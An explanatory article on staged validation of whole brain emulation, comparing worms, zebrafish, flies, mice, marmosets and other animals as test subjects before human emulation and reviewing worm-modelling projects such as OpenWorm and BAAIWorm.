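# Emulating animals first as a test of human brain emulation

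## What testing brain emulation on animals first means

Whole brain emulation, popularly called uploading, means scanning a particular brain in fine detail and using the scan to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would have. No one has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal, not even the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers mapped four decades ago. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Some neuroscientists want an emulated brain they can stop, copy and inspect, and some clinicians want to try treatments on one. Other people hope to survive as software, or to get AI systems modeled on the human brain.

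Scanning a brain at the necessary resolution destroys it, so a person who volunteers gets one attempt. Staged validation is the proposal to test the method on animals first. The builder (the person, company or AI system that turns a scan into a running emulation) would emulate worms, flies and mice, compare the emulations with the animals they came from, and turn to people only once the method has passed.

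### From brain to running model

The work begins while the animal is alive. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how researchers image thousands of neurons at once with fluorescent indicators, or insert electrodes that record individual spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which most neurons signal. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light to test what effect they have on the rest of the network.

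After the animal dies, technicians fix its brain chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Alternatively, they can use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that synapses, the junctions between neurons, are visible under an ordinary light microscope. This method also preserves labels on particular proteins, whereas electron microscopy reveals little about proteins. Software traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at roughly $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map and about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish.

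A connectome doesn't specify how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a neuron fires. The builder therefore has to choose equations for the neurons, from simple units that fire at a threshold to models that track individual ion channels, and tune their parameters until the model reproduces recordings made while the animal was alive. Where there are no recordings, the builder has to infer the parameters from structure, and many remain unconstrained. In the last step, embodiment, the builder connects the model to a simulated or robotic body, feeds it sensory input and watches what it does. The builder can then test the finished model against neural recordings held back from tuning and against the animal's behaviour.

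Some steps of brain emulation are more feasible in some species than in others. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. The best efforts covered about 80 per cent of the larval zebrafish brain and half of the worm's nervous system. The researchers expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult, whereas a microscope can scan fixed tissue for as long as necessary. They therefore propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, then applying the results to larger brains. Under this plan, small-animal work would serve as a rehearsal of the procedure and also provide the rules for setting a human model's parameters.

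### Emulation and simulation

The field takes its central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report that came out of an Oxford workshop and is usually known as the roadmap. A brain in state *x(t)* at time *t* receives input *I*, moves to a new state *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))* and produces output *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A model has its own state *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G*. It is a simulation if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes models in which *G* produces the right outputs but the internal states change by a different rule from the brain's.

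The definition is too demanding if taken literally, because brains are probably chaotic and two copies with minute differences would soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does only what the original might have done.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Both might do equally well on questions close to the diary's contents, so a test has to go beyond the material the builder used.

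The terminology varies. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) uses "emulator" for models that learn to predict behaviour purely from past neural activity and behaviour, which could be simulations in the roadmap's terms. A model can also have the right sort of internals and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues use "minimal brain emulation" for a model detailed enough to count as a candidate, and treat its faithfulness to the biological original as a separate quantity to measure.

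### How much success an animal can show

Sandberg and Bostrom grade success in levels. The lower levels cover a parts list, the scan, the database and a model that produces basic brain activity such as sleeping and waking states. The upper levels concern behaviour, individuality and the mind.

| Level | What the emulation must do | Could an animal emulation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, species-generic | Show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species | Yes |
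| 5, individual | Resemble its own source brain more than any other, with most memories and skills intact | Yes |
| 6a, social role | Fill a social role such as a job; at the limit, pass for the original among acquaintances | Only by loose analogy |
| 6b, mind | Have the same kind of subjective experience as the original | Possibly, but behaviour would not settle it |
| 6c, personal identity | Be the original individual, or a continuation that counts as survival | No animal test could settle it |

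The roadmap's level 4 is worded for humans, but a fly has species-typical behaviour too. Level 5 explicitly mentions animals: someone who knew the animal that supplied the brain should be able to recognise it in the emulation. Level 6a fits animals poorly because a mouse has no job or conversation to keep up. The nearest equivalent would be acceptance by its cage-mates, but the emulation might fail that test because of its robot body.

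Part of the difficulty with 6b and 6c is getting evidence, and using human subjects does not solve that. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving by emulation would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. Its testimony would be evidence of the original's opinions, but not of whether the original had survived.

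Sandberg and Bostrom set aside the three parts of level 6 and say it is not obvious how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them. Animal tests can therefore support claims up to level 5, but claims about a person's values need further argument.

### The argument for staging

The roadmap takes its general demand for tests from the computer scientist Nick Szabo. In *Falsifiable design*, Szabo (2007) began with patent law, which requires an inventor to describe an invention well enough for another engineer to build it. Technologies that are decades away cannot meet that condition, so Szabo relaxed it to require only enough description to start a series of experiments. These would lead to a working invention if they succeeded, and would show that the design probably cannot work if they failed. The designer has to list the untested assumptions, map the uncertainties, and find the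 experiments that reduce them, so that a bad design fails before the large investments. Szabo would accept mathematics alone in computer science and the simplest physics, but would require experiments in chemistry and biology, which brain emulation depends on.

Sandberg and Bostrom's main uncertainties are whether there is a scale below which the brain's fine detail stops mattering to its larger workings, at what level to build the model if there is, and how much of a neuron's function can be read from a microscope image. Emulation would face a serious problem if no such scale exists, and researchers can test this on small animals with relatively few resources.

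Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the workshop, thought the list missed the hardest problem. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, he said the document was not really a roadmap, because it dealt almost entirely with acquiring structure and passed over system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. System identification is the parameter-setting step of the pipeline, where a scan helps least.

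Spelled out, the case for animals first has three premises.

1. Researchers can measure an animal's behaviour and some of its brain activity before the scan, and compare the emulation with those measurements afterwards.
2. If the method has lost or distorted something that matters to the animal's behaviour, the comparison will usually show it.
3. The method's errors are alike across species, so that a method which would go wrong on a human brain tends to go wrong on animal brains too.

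Therefore, a method that passes on animals is more likely to work on people than the same method untested.

The argument depends most on premise 3, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new method has a 20 per cent chance of working on people, and methods that would work on people pass the animal tests 90 per cent of the time. If methods that would fail on people pass only 30 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the new method works on people from 20 to about 43 per cent. But if most of what goes wrong in people does not go wrong in mice, methods that would fail on people might pass 80 per cent of the time. A pass would then raise the chance only to about 22 per cent, and we would learn almost nothing from the animal tests.

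The premise has some support. Neurons in very different animals work by much the same biophysics, and Koene wondered whether anything except scale separates emulating a fly from emulating a human. He was more doubtful about the worm. Its neurons do not spike, and each of the 302 is close to being its own type, so he compared them to 302 different brain regions. A method could fail on the worm for reasons that don't apply to humans, or succeed without showing much about whether it would work on humans. Koene thought the fruit fly was a much better match for mammals because it sees and walks on limbs. The order in which to emulate species depends largely on where premise 3 holds.

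The premise also has a methodological weakness. Builders can tune a fish emulation to recordings of most of the fish's brain, but for a human they will have recordings of very little of the brain and will infer the rest from its structure. Success with the first method is poor evidence that the second will work, even if both use the same scanner. For the test to carry over to humans, builders should have to emulate some of the animals under human conditions, with most of the recordings withheld until the model is finished.

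Premise 2 is open to doubt for errors that take time to appear. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), whose author worked on it with a language model, distinguishes the rules for how neurons respond from moment to moment from the rules for how synapses change over hours and days, which are far less well understood. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for synaptic change might be recognisable but altered in learning, emotional control and personality, rather like someone on long-term medication, and a ten-minute behavioural test would miss the difference.

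### When the builder is an AI system

On the roadmap's hypothesis, a human builder would only need to know the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change state, and intelligent behaviour should emerge even if nobody can explain how. Outsiders could still check the builder's method. They could ask why the builder chose a certain neuron model, repeat a step, and find a mistake before any test was run. If an AI system produces the emulation by a process that nobody can follow, outsiders can't make these checks, and confidence in the emulation has to come entirely from the tests.

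AI systems already make models of brain activity by searching for programs that score well on a benchmark. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), a language model writes candidate programs and a search procedure keeps developing the promising ones. The team tried it on ZAPBench, a benchmark built on a two-hour recording of a larval zebrafish's brain. The program it found predicted the activity better than every competing model, except when predicting one time step ahead. It is unclear whether the program works anything like the fish's own mechanism, since nobody fully knows that mechanism.

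Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, call this the verification gap. They avoided it by using a simulated zebrafish whose mechanism they knew, with a body, camera eyes and a circuit that makes it turn to follow moving patterns. They gave a similar AI search the activity of 36 units of that circuit under three kinds of visual motion, withheld a fourth kind, and scored the candidates by prediction error. The best unconstrained program beat the standard forecasting models at every time range, but it failed on the fourth kind of motion, and the influences between neurons implied by its code did not match the real circuit. When the researchers gave the search a list of which connections existed, it found a model that had the right signs and roughly the right strengths and also worked on the fourth kind of motion.

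They also scored the true circuit. Without its sensory input, it predicted activity worse than a naive forecast that activity would stay at its average. A builder selecting on that score alone would have rejected the correct circuit.

The experiment is small and artificial, and its programs were in Python, which a patient person could read. An emulation would also start from a connectome, the kind of information that made the search succeed here. Still, the fourth stimulus exposed the bad model from the outside. It was a held-out test, so the builder could not tune the model to it, as a builder can with tests it sees.

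*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that even a superintelligent builder would almost certainly want to scan and emulate at least one whole mouse brain, and plausibly many, before a human one. Scanning destroys the brain, so if a person's scan missed a molecule that matters, it could not be repeated. It estimates that the mouse work would add at least several months, assuming an optimistic two months for each round of building and testing.

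## Which animals to emulate, and in what order

The main proposals all call for emulating some mammal, usually a mouse, before a person. They differ over what should come before the mouse, partly because the early animals serve different purposes. Some researchers want to learn how much biological detail a model needs. Others want to convince funders that emulation can work at all, and one company treats the fly as a starting point for bigger brains.

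### The proposals

Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, want to begin with the worm. Engineers can design a microchip on a computer, they argue, because they know what each transistor does, but nobody has the equivalent knowledge for the neurons of a whole brain. To get it for the worm, researchers would switch on neurons with light, singly or in groups, and record how the others respond to build a map of inputs and outputs. They would then map the molecules and wiring of the same worms. Existing datasets are hard to combine this way because they came from different worms. Researchers could test the resulting model by deleting an ion channel from it and comparing it with a real worm gene-edited to lack the same channel.

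So small an animal is a practical choice because a laboratory has to stimulate and record a living brain whole, whereas it can cut up a dead brain and scan the pieces in parallel. After the worm, Boyden and Körding would move on to the larval zebrafish, the mouse and perhaps the human.

Zanichelli and colleagues would work on the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly in no set order. Their "detail-first" strategy is to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individual animals, build models, and find out which kinds of data the models need. Meanwhile, other teams would develop cheaper ways to map mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues think validated emulations of small animals would help guide and justify the much larger spending on mammals.

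Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, proposed insects as an intermediate goal, partly because a working virtual insect would make emulating a mammalian brain seem less far-fetched to research funders. Collins thought this was achievable within 20 years, but set a high standard. The emulation had to use the insect's actual wiring, model neurons with their branches, and approximately simulate the rest of the body.

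Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, intends to go straight from fly to mouse. In March 2026 it announced that it had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports a plan to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. The company is optimistic because its fly model contains so little. Eon Systems (2026) attributes the model's success to a wiring map, the number of synapses in each connection, a record of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a very simple model neuron. If wiring carries that much of the information, emulating bigger brains mostly requires scanning them. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) called the fly a work in progress and a first step. Zanichelli and colleagues, who propose the detail-first plan,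 disclose that one of them, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon.

### The five usual candidates

The table shows where each species stands in late 2026. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and those for the mouse and the human date from September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | State of the connectome | Largest share of neurons recorded at once | Behaviour available for testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
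| Worm | 302 | About ten maps, from worms of both sexes and several ages | About 50% | Crawling, finding food and preferred temperatures, sleep, simple associations |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | Several whole-brain scans; proofreading well advanced on one fish with recorded activity | About 80%, roughly once a second | Holding position in a current, startle, hunting, habituation, simple associations |
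| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord | No firm figure; microscopes resolve single cells mainly in the upper part of the brain | Walking, flight, grooming, courtship song, fighting, learning, individual habits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex (0.2% of the brain), partly proofread | About 1%, near the surface of the cortex | Navigation, flexible learning, social rank, care of young, stable personality differences |
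| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex (0.00007% of the brain), mostly not proofread | About 100 neurons from one probe, or a billionth | All of these kinds, and speech |

Zebrafish work has advanced the most since the 2025 survey. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, is part of a collaboration that is mapping the wiring of a six-day-old fish and pairing the map with the same fish's recorded activity. Janelia expected the proofreading to take about 35 person-years, close to the 33 needed for the female fly's brain, and planned to release a draft map before finishing. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* also describes the fully proofread fish map as upcoming. A Harvard conference poster, *Recurrent networks across inter- and intra- regions*, already reports feedback loops at several scales in a fish whose muscle output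 and neural activity the team recorded.

Harvard and Google released a separate dataset, Fish1, that includes chemical labels. It contains 187,053 cell bodies from the brain, spinal cord and ganglia of a seven-day-old fish. According to *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (2025), it has 30 million synapses, and genetic labels mark more than 40,000 of the neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. The detail-first strategy calls for all the data to come from the same individual, but here the wiring and activity come from one fish, and the wiring and chemical labels from another.

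### How much of a brain the recordings can check

Two models can produce the same behaviour from different internal activity, and recordings of neural activity are the most direct way to tell them apart. The share of neurons that can be recorded is smaller in animals more like us, falling from most of them in the fish to about one in 70 in the mouse.

The 80 per cent figure for the fish is generous. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a recording of about 80,000 neurons, which is 80 per cent of a brain with 100,000 neurons but 57 per cent of one with 140,000, the number Janelia counts. The microscope also takes only about one picture a second, while some of the fish's neurons fire 40 to 50 times a second. A newer method measures voltage more than 200 times a second, fast enough to catch individual spikes, but it has covered only a quarter to a third of the brain, in a single fish.

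The fly has about as many neurons as the fish but is harder to record. Air-filled tubes in its brain scatter light, and its neurons are so small and tightly packed that whole-brain recording methods generally cannot distinguish individual cells. Researchers compensate with genetic tools that let them record, activate or silence one type of neuron at a time. A tester could therefore use many flies to check a fly model one neuron type at a time, but could not check every type at once in the fly whose brain was modeled.

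In the mouse, the difficulty is recording from deep in the brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest recordings cover a million neurons, all in the upper part of the cortex. A random sample of that size from the whole brain would let a tester estimate how often the model goes wrong to within a fraction of a percentage point, if the model's errors on different neurons were independent. But the microscope recordings miss the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement and contains about 52 million of the mouse's neurons, so a model with a faulty cerebellum might still match them well. Electrodes reach deeper, but pick up a few thousand neurons at most.

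The fish is therefore the best animal in which to try emulation under human conditions, without recordings to tune the model to. One team would model a fish from its scan and recordings of its brain activity, and another would model the same fish from the scan alone. Testers could then compare both models with activity that neither team had seen, across most of a vertebrate brain. In a mouse, they could check the scan-only model only in the upper cortex and wherever someone had placed an electrode.

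### What makes a species a useful stage

The choice of animal depends on how much individuals differ as well as on how easy they are to record. Every worm neuron has a name and sits in nearly the same place in every worm, so researchers can pool data from many animals. Pooling makes a model easier to build, but a model of the average worm might pass almost any test that a model of a particular worm would pass. Even so, up to 40 or 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age, and nobody yet knows how much this matters for emulation. A person who volunteers wants their own brain emulated, so at least one stage needs animals that reliably differ from one another. Flies are suitable because even genetically identical flies have individual habits, such as a preference for turning left, that last for days.

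The worm's neurons also signal in unusual ways. They mostly don't spike, and they rely heavily on peptides and other signals that bypass synapses. Boyden and Körding accept that researchers must test findings from the worm in other species, but point out that work on sea slugs and crabs uncovered principles that held in mammals, such as how certain enzymes regulate the strength of synapses.

The worm is a better guide to what a model should include than to what it can omit, because wrongly adding a feature does less harm than wrongly leaving one out. If a worm model fails without peptides, a builder who then adds them to a mouse model that does not need them wastes money. But if the worm model works without some feature that mammals depend on, a builder who leaves it out of the mouse model gets a faulty emulation.

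A useful stage also needs an animal that learns and lives long enough to show it. Larval zebrafish start to habituate to repeated stimuli at five days old, and long-term habituation requires them to make new proteins. But researchers usually image them at five or six days, when they still have little memory or individuality. Their brains are also growing so fast that they can change substantially in a few hours, so a brain recorded the day before a scan is somewhat different by the time it is scanned. After a week or two, most fish are too pigmented for whole-brain imaging. *Danionella*, a tiny relative of the zebrafish, is one way around this because it stays transparent as an adult. Zanichelli and colleagues list it among the species they could not cover.

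Adult flies are more stable. They live for 25 to 85 days, and one team imaged the same flies repeatedly for up to 50 days through a resealable window in the head. Testers can therefore look for errors that take weeks to appear, such as wrong rules for how synapses change. Mice live for two or three years, so they allow even longer tests.

Only mammals have a layered neocortex, on which human language and planning depend, so success with insects or fish would not show that a method can handle a neocortex. The mouse is the cheapest of the five candidates that could show this. Even so, a mouse programme could cost from $100 million to a billion dollars, while a worm model runs on an ordinary computer. Cost and the risk of making animals suffer are both reasons to settle as many questions as possible before emulating a mouse.

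### Honeybees and songbirds

By these criteria, some animals outside the usual five seem to deserve more attention than they get. The honeybee has roughly a million neurons, which puts it between the fly and the mouse, a range that none of the usual five covers. Collins notes that bees can count, remember for months, and use dances to tell nest-mates where food is.

A bee's dance would make an unusual test because it encodes the direction and distance of a food site in a form that human observers can read. Researchers could train a bee to visit a feeder, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation, given a suitable virtual body and hive, danced the right location. The emulated bee would be reporting a particular memory, which a fly can show only by where it goes or what it avoids. However, bee researchers lack the genetic tools and finished brain maps available for the fly. Scanning time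 is another drawback. Collins calculated that imaging one fly brain by electron microscopy took more than a month, and doubted that the method would scale easily to a bee. X-ray scanning would be much faster, but its resolution is lower.

Songbirds offer a good test of individual memory. A young male zebra finch copies his song from an adult, usually his father, and then sings it with little change for the rest of his life. Testers could record the song before the scan and use software to measure how closely the emulation's song matches it. A model of the average finch would fail because each male's song is distinct.

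A finch has more neurons than a mouse and no layered neocortex, so emulating a whole finch might take as many resources as emulating a mouse and would leave the neocortex untested. Scanning and emulating only the linked clusters of neurons that produce the finch's song would require fewer. This would test whether the method preserves a learned skill, but success would not show that an emulation of the rest of the brain would work.

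### Skipping the fish

Eon's route goes from an insect to a mammal in one step, multiplying the number of neurons by about 500. A larval zebrafish's brain has no more neurons than the fly's, but emulating it as an intermediate stage would add the vertebrate body plan, including a cerebellum. Purkinje cells, a type of neuron in the fish's cerebellum, fire two kinds of spike, one about nine times a second and the other about once every three seconds. A model neuron with only one kind of spike, like the one in Eon's fly, could not reproduce this. Testers could use recordings from a fish to find out whether the omission disrupts the rest of the brain. In a mouse, the same fault would be in a region that microscopes can't reach.

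Modelling a fish might take Eon some months, because the recordings exist and Janelia and its partners are already doing the proofreading, which is the slowest part. Eon could object that this is still time spent on an animal with almost no medical use, and that it would have to emulate the mouse afterwards anyway. But skipping the fish would save less time than it appears to, and Eon would give up the only vertebrate in which most of a model's activity can be compared with that of a real brain.

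A moving simulated fly also doesn't show that the method is ready for a mouse. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* described a neural network based on a worm's connectome that could drive a simulated fly's body. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body crawl, lifelike movement is only weak evidence that the fly's own wiring is producing the behavior.

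### A primate between mouse and human

The step from mouse to human is larger still, because a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. The obvious intermediate is the marmoset, a small monkey with around 600 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a marmoset scan would produce about 12 times as much data as a mouse scan, and a human scan roughly 200 times as much as a marmoset scan, so a marmoset would let engineers practice at a manageable scale.

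The biological case is stronger. A person with a mouse's eyesight would be legally blind, whereas marmosets, like people, rely heavily on vision. Marmosets also live in families, take turns when calling to one another, and have areas at the front of the cortex with no clear counterpart in mice. Individual neurons may differ too. One comparison found that cortical neurons in the macaque, a larger monkey, receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than those in the mouse. If each input has a stronger effect in primates, a rule learned from mice for estimating a synapse's strength from its size would make emulated primate neurons fire too little. Tests on mice could not reveal this error, because the rule would be correct for mice.

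However, a marmoset emulation would be even harder to check than a mouse emulation. Recording a million neurons, as researchers have done in mice, would cover less than 0.2 per cent of the brain, so testers would have to depend on behaviour. The stage would add years and great expense, and it would raise more serious moral concerns than any other stage before a human. Marmosets also cannot talk, so the emulation would leave many questions about people unanswered.

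Human tissue could reveal some of what a primate would. Surgeons sometimes remove pieces of cortex when treating epilepsy, and laboratories can keep slices alive long enough to inject current into individual cells, block chosen ion channels and measure how pairs of neurons affect each other. A laboratory could make these measurements, scan the same slice, and ask the builder to predict the results from the scan using rules learned in mice. This test should reveal errors in the predicted strength of human synapses. A slice would not reveal faults that depend on connections between distant regions, or on a whole brain running for weeks.

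The slice test should therefore come first, and its result should decide whether to emulate a marmoset. If the mouse rules predict human tissue well, emulating a marmoset would add fairly little. If the builder has to change the rules substantially, the revised method will never have produced a working brain. Emulating a marmoset would then be the only way to test the new rules in a whole primate brain before using them on a person.

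## The worm: a complete wiring diagram and an incomplete model

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since 1986 and have tried to build working models of the worm since at least the early 1990s. They have enough computing power, but nobody has produced a model that does most of what a worm does, or one whose neurons respond to stimulation as a worm's do.

### A map made from several worms

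John White and his colleagues spent about 15 years on the 1986 map. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and could not handle the job, so they traced the neurons by hand in coloured ink on printed electron micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the micrographs came from five animals: three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male. No worm ever had exactly the wiring on the map, so there is no individual animal against which to test the model's fidelity.

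A composite could even misrepresent the species. Suppose worms with a weak connection in one place usually have a strong one elsewhere to compensate. A map that takes the first connection from one worm and the second from another could describe a circuit that would not work in any worm. Nobody knows how often this happens.

Other teams have since mapped single worms. Their maps match closely on which neurons touch, but less closely on where touching neurons form synapses, and they often omit gap junctions. Because neural activity has been recorded only in other worms, modelers still can't check a model against the worm whose wiring it uses.

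### OpenWorm

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, set out to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its behaviour. *OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a chain of programs. Two store published facts about the worm's anatomy and models of its ion channels. A third, c302, turns these into equations for the neurons and calculates how strongly each muscle is activated. The last, Sibernetic, converts the activation into forces on a simulated body and calculates how the body bends and moves through fluid or gel. Project members can then compare the simulated movements with videos of real worms.

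In the 2018 version, the neurons sent signals to the body but received no information about the worm's posture or surroundings, so the model could not react to anything it touched. The modellers also set the neurons' electrical activity by hand at the start. The simulated crawling therefore shows that the body model can turn plausible motor signals into plausible movement, but it provides little evidence that the worm's wiring would produce those signals on its own.

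The project also lacked recordings of the electrical currents through the large majority of the worm's types of ion channel, so OpenWorm had to estimate them from related channels in other species. Sarma and colleagues called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". Their next goal was tap withdrawal, in which a worm backs away when someone taps its dish. To reproduce it, the model would have to sense the tap and switch from crawling forwards to backwards. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still credited OpenWorm only with basic locomotion.

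### A worm's wiring in other bodies

In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, used a simplified version of the worm's wiring diagram to control a Lego robot. A sonar sensor stood in for the worm's nose, and the program added up the output of the motor neurons to drive the wheels. The robot stopped and backed away from obstacles, and some news stories described it as a worm's brain uploaded into a robot.

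That description is greatly exaggerated. The program had no measured synapse strengths, and Busbice had to decide how the output of neurons that normally bend a worm's body should turn a wheel. A wheeled robot can do little but drive forwards, reverse and turn, so many other networks that react to a sensor would make it behave in much the same way.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) deliberately demonstrated the problem with the worm-driven fly that The Transmitter reported on. The team randomly connected 148 sensors in a simulated fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They left the worm's wiring untrained and trained only a separate artificial network, which turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The fly walked with joint movements and leg coordination like those of real flies. Brunton and colleagues argue that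 random wiring would have worked just as well. A builder who wants to credit the wiring for a behaviour should therefore scramble the wiring, retrain everything else, and show that the behaviour gets worse.

Lifelike crawling does not require simulated neurons. *A leap in behavioral modelling*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes a mathematical model that generates a sequence of worm body shapes and calculates how they would propel the animal. The simulated worm closely matched real worms in speed and in how often they changed behaviour.

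### BAAIWorm and later models

BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, completed the feedback loop between sensing and movement, which OpenWorm had not done. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons respond, its muscles contract, and its movement changes what it senses next. It zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does.

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model's builders simulated 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. They checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and assigned parameters to the others according to function. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. But they did not strictly require each synapse to match the neurotransmitter that the real neuron uses, so a connection that excites its target in the worm might inhibit it in the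 model.

The builders compared how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together in the model and in the recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, so the model was typically off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This measures how well they tuned the model, since they had adjusted the synapses to recordings of this kind. Removing the synapses or gap junctions disrupted the network's activity and impaired forward movement. But removing synapses from the digital sphinx would probably stop the fly walking too, because its added network had learned to work with that particular wiring. The result shows that the model depends on its connections, but not that those connections work as they do in the worm.

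*From small brains to smart machines* (2026), a review of worm circuits and artificial intelligence, claims that a closed-loop model of this type can replace some time-consuming experiments on living worms. BAAIWorm could replace only a few, since it reproduces one behaviour with fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

In 2024 another team left out the biophysics altogether and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' future activity. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, from how quickly the predictions improved with more data, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then, the networks would be simulations rather than emulations, because the team trained them only to match the neurons' activity, whatever its cause.

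### Stimulating neurons one at a time

The best evidence on how much the wiring determines the worm's neural activity comes from Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and contain a fluorescent indicator of activity. They held each worm still under a microscope and, every 30 seconds, stimulated a single neuron for up to half a second while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

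For each pair, they checked whether stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed a strict statistical test. In many other pairs, the second neuron responded on some trials but not on others, so the researchers could not say whether the two were connected. Signals could travel through other neurons on the way, and the shortest route through the wiring between neurons that passed the test averaged 2.1 steps.

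The researchers then used a model to predict the responses from the wiring diagram. The model took the strength of each connection from the anatomy and used gene expression to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair. Many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no functional connection, while other pairs responded strongly although the model predicted almost no response.

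One possible cause was that the model had the right connections but the wrong strengths. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, using only the connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but was still poor.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing dense-core vesicles. These packets carry peptides and chemicals such as dopamine, which can drift through the fluid between cells and reach neurons that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections than ordinary worms, and the wiring diagram predicted their responses better, though still poorly. Signalling outside synapses is therefore one reason the wiring diagram predicts poorly, but probably not the only one.

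The neuron RID is a clear example. It has few outgoing synapses, and based on the wiring, stimulating it should not affect three types of sensory neuron. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants. The shortest wired routes to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses. The true number is probably higher, since the search would miss pairs that also have a wired route.

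Some of these peptide signals took effect in less than a second and do much the same job as an ordinary synapse. Neuroscientists usually think of peptides as slow neuromodulators, which change how readily neurons respond over minutes or hours. A model meant to reproduce a few seconds of behaviour could leave out peptides that act that slowly, but it would need to include the fast ones.

The experiment has weaknesses. The genetic changes slowed the worms' crawling to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and their neurons may have behaved unusually too. The model that made predictions from the wiring also relied on assumptions about how quickly neurons respond. However, the RID result does not depend on the model, because the difference between ordinary and mutant worms is visible in the recordings.

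Randi and colleagues also used their measurements to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. These predictions were more accurate than those based on the wiring diagram, so stimulation experiments can supply at least some of the information missing from the diagram.

### The peptide network

The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and around 150 receptors for them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2023 researchers had identified 461 pairs of a peptide and a receptor it activates. The same peptide or receptor may appear in several pairs.

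The list, combined with data on which neurons make each peptide and receptor, shows which neurons could influence one another without a synapse. Some of its predictions have held up. The three types of neuron that responded unexpectedly to RID all have receptors for peptides that RID produces. An earlier analysis of gene expression had placed AVD, a pair of neurons involved in backward crawling, among the 25 best-connected cells in the peptide network. AVD appeared repeatedly among the 53 pairs that Randi and colleagues found.

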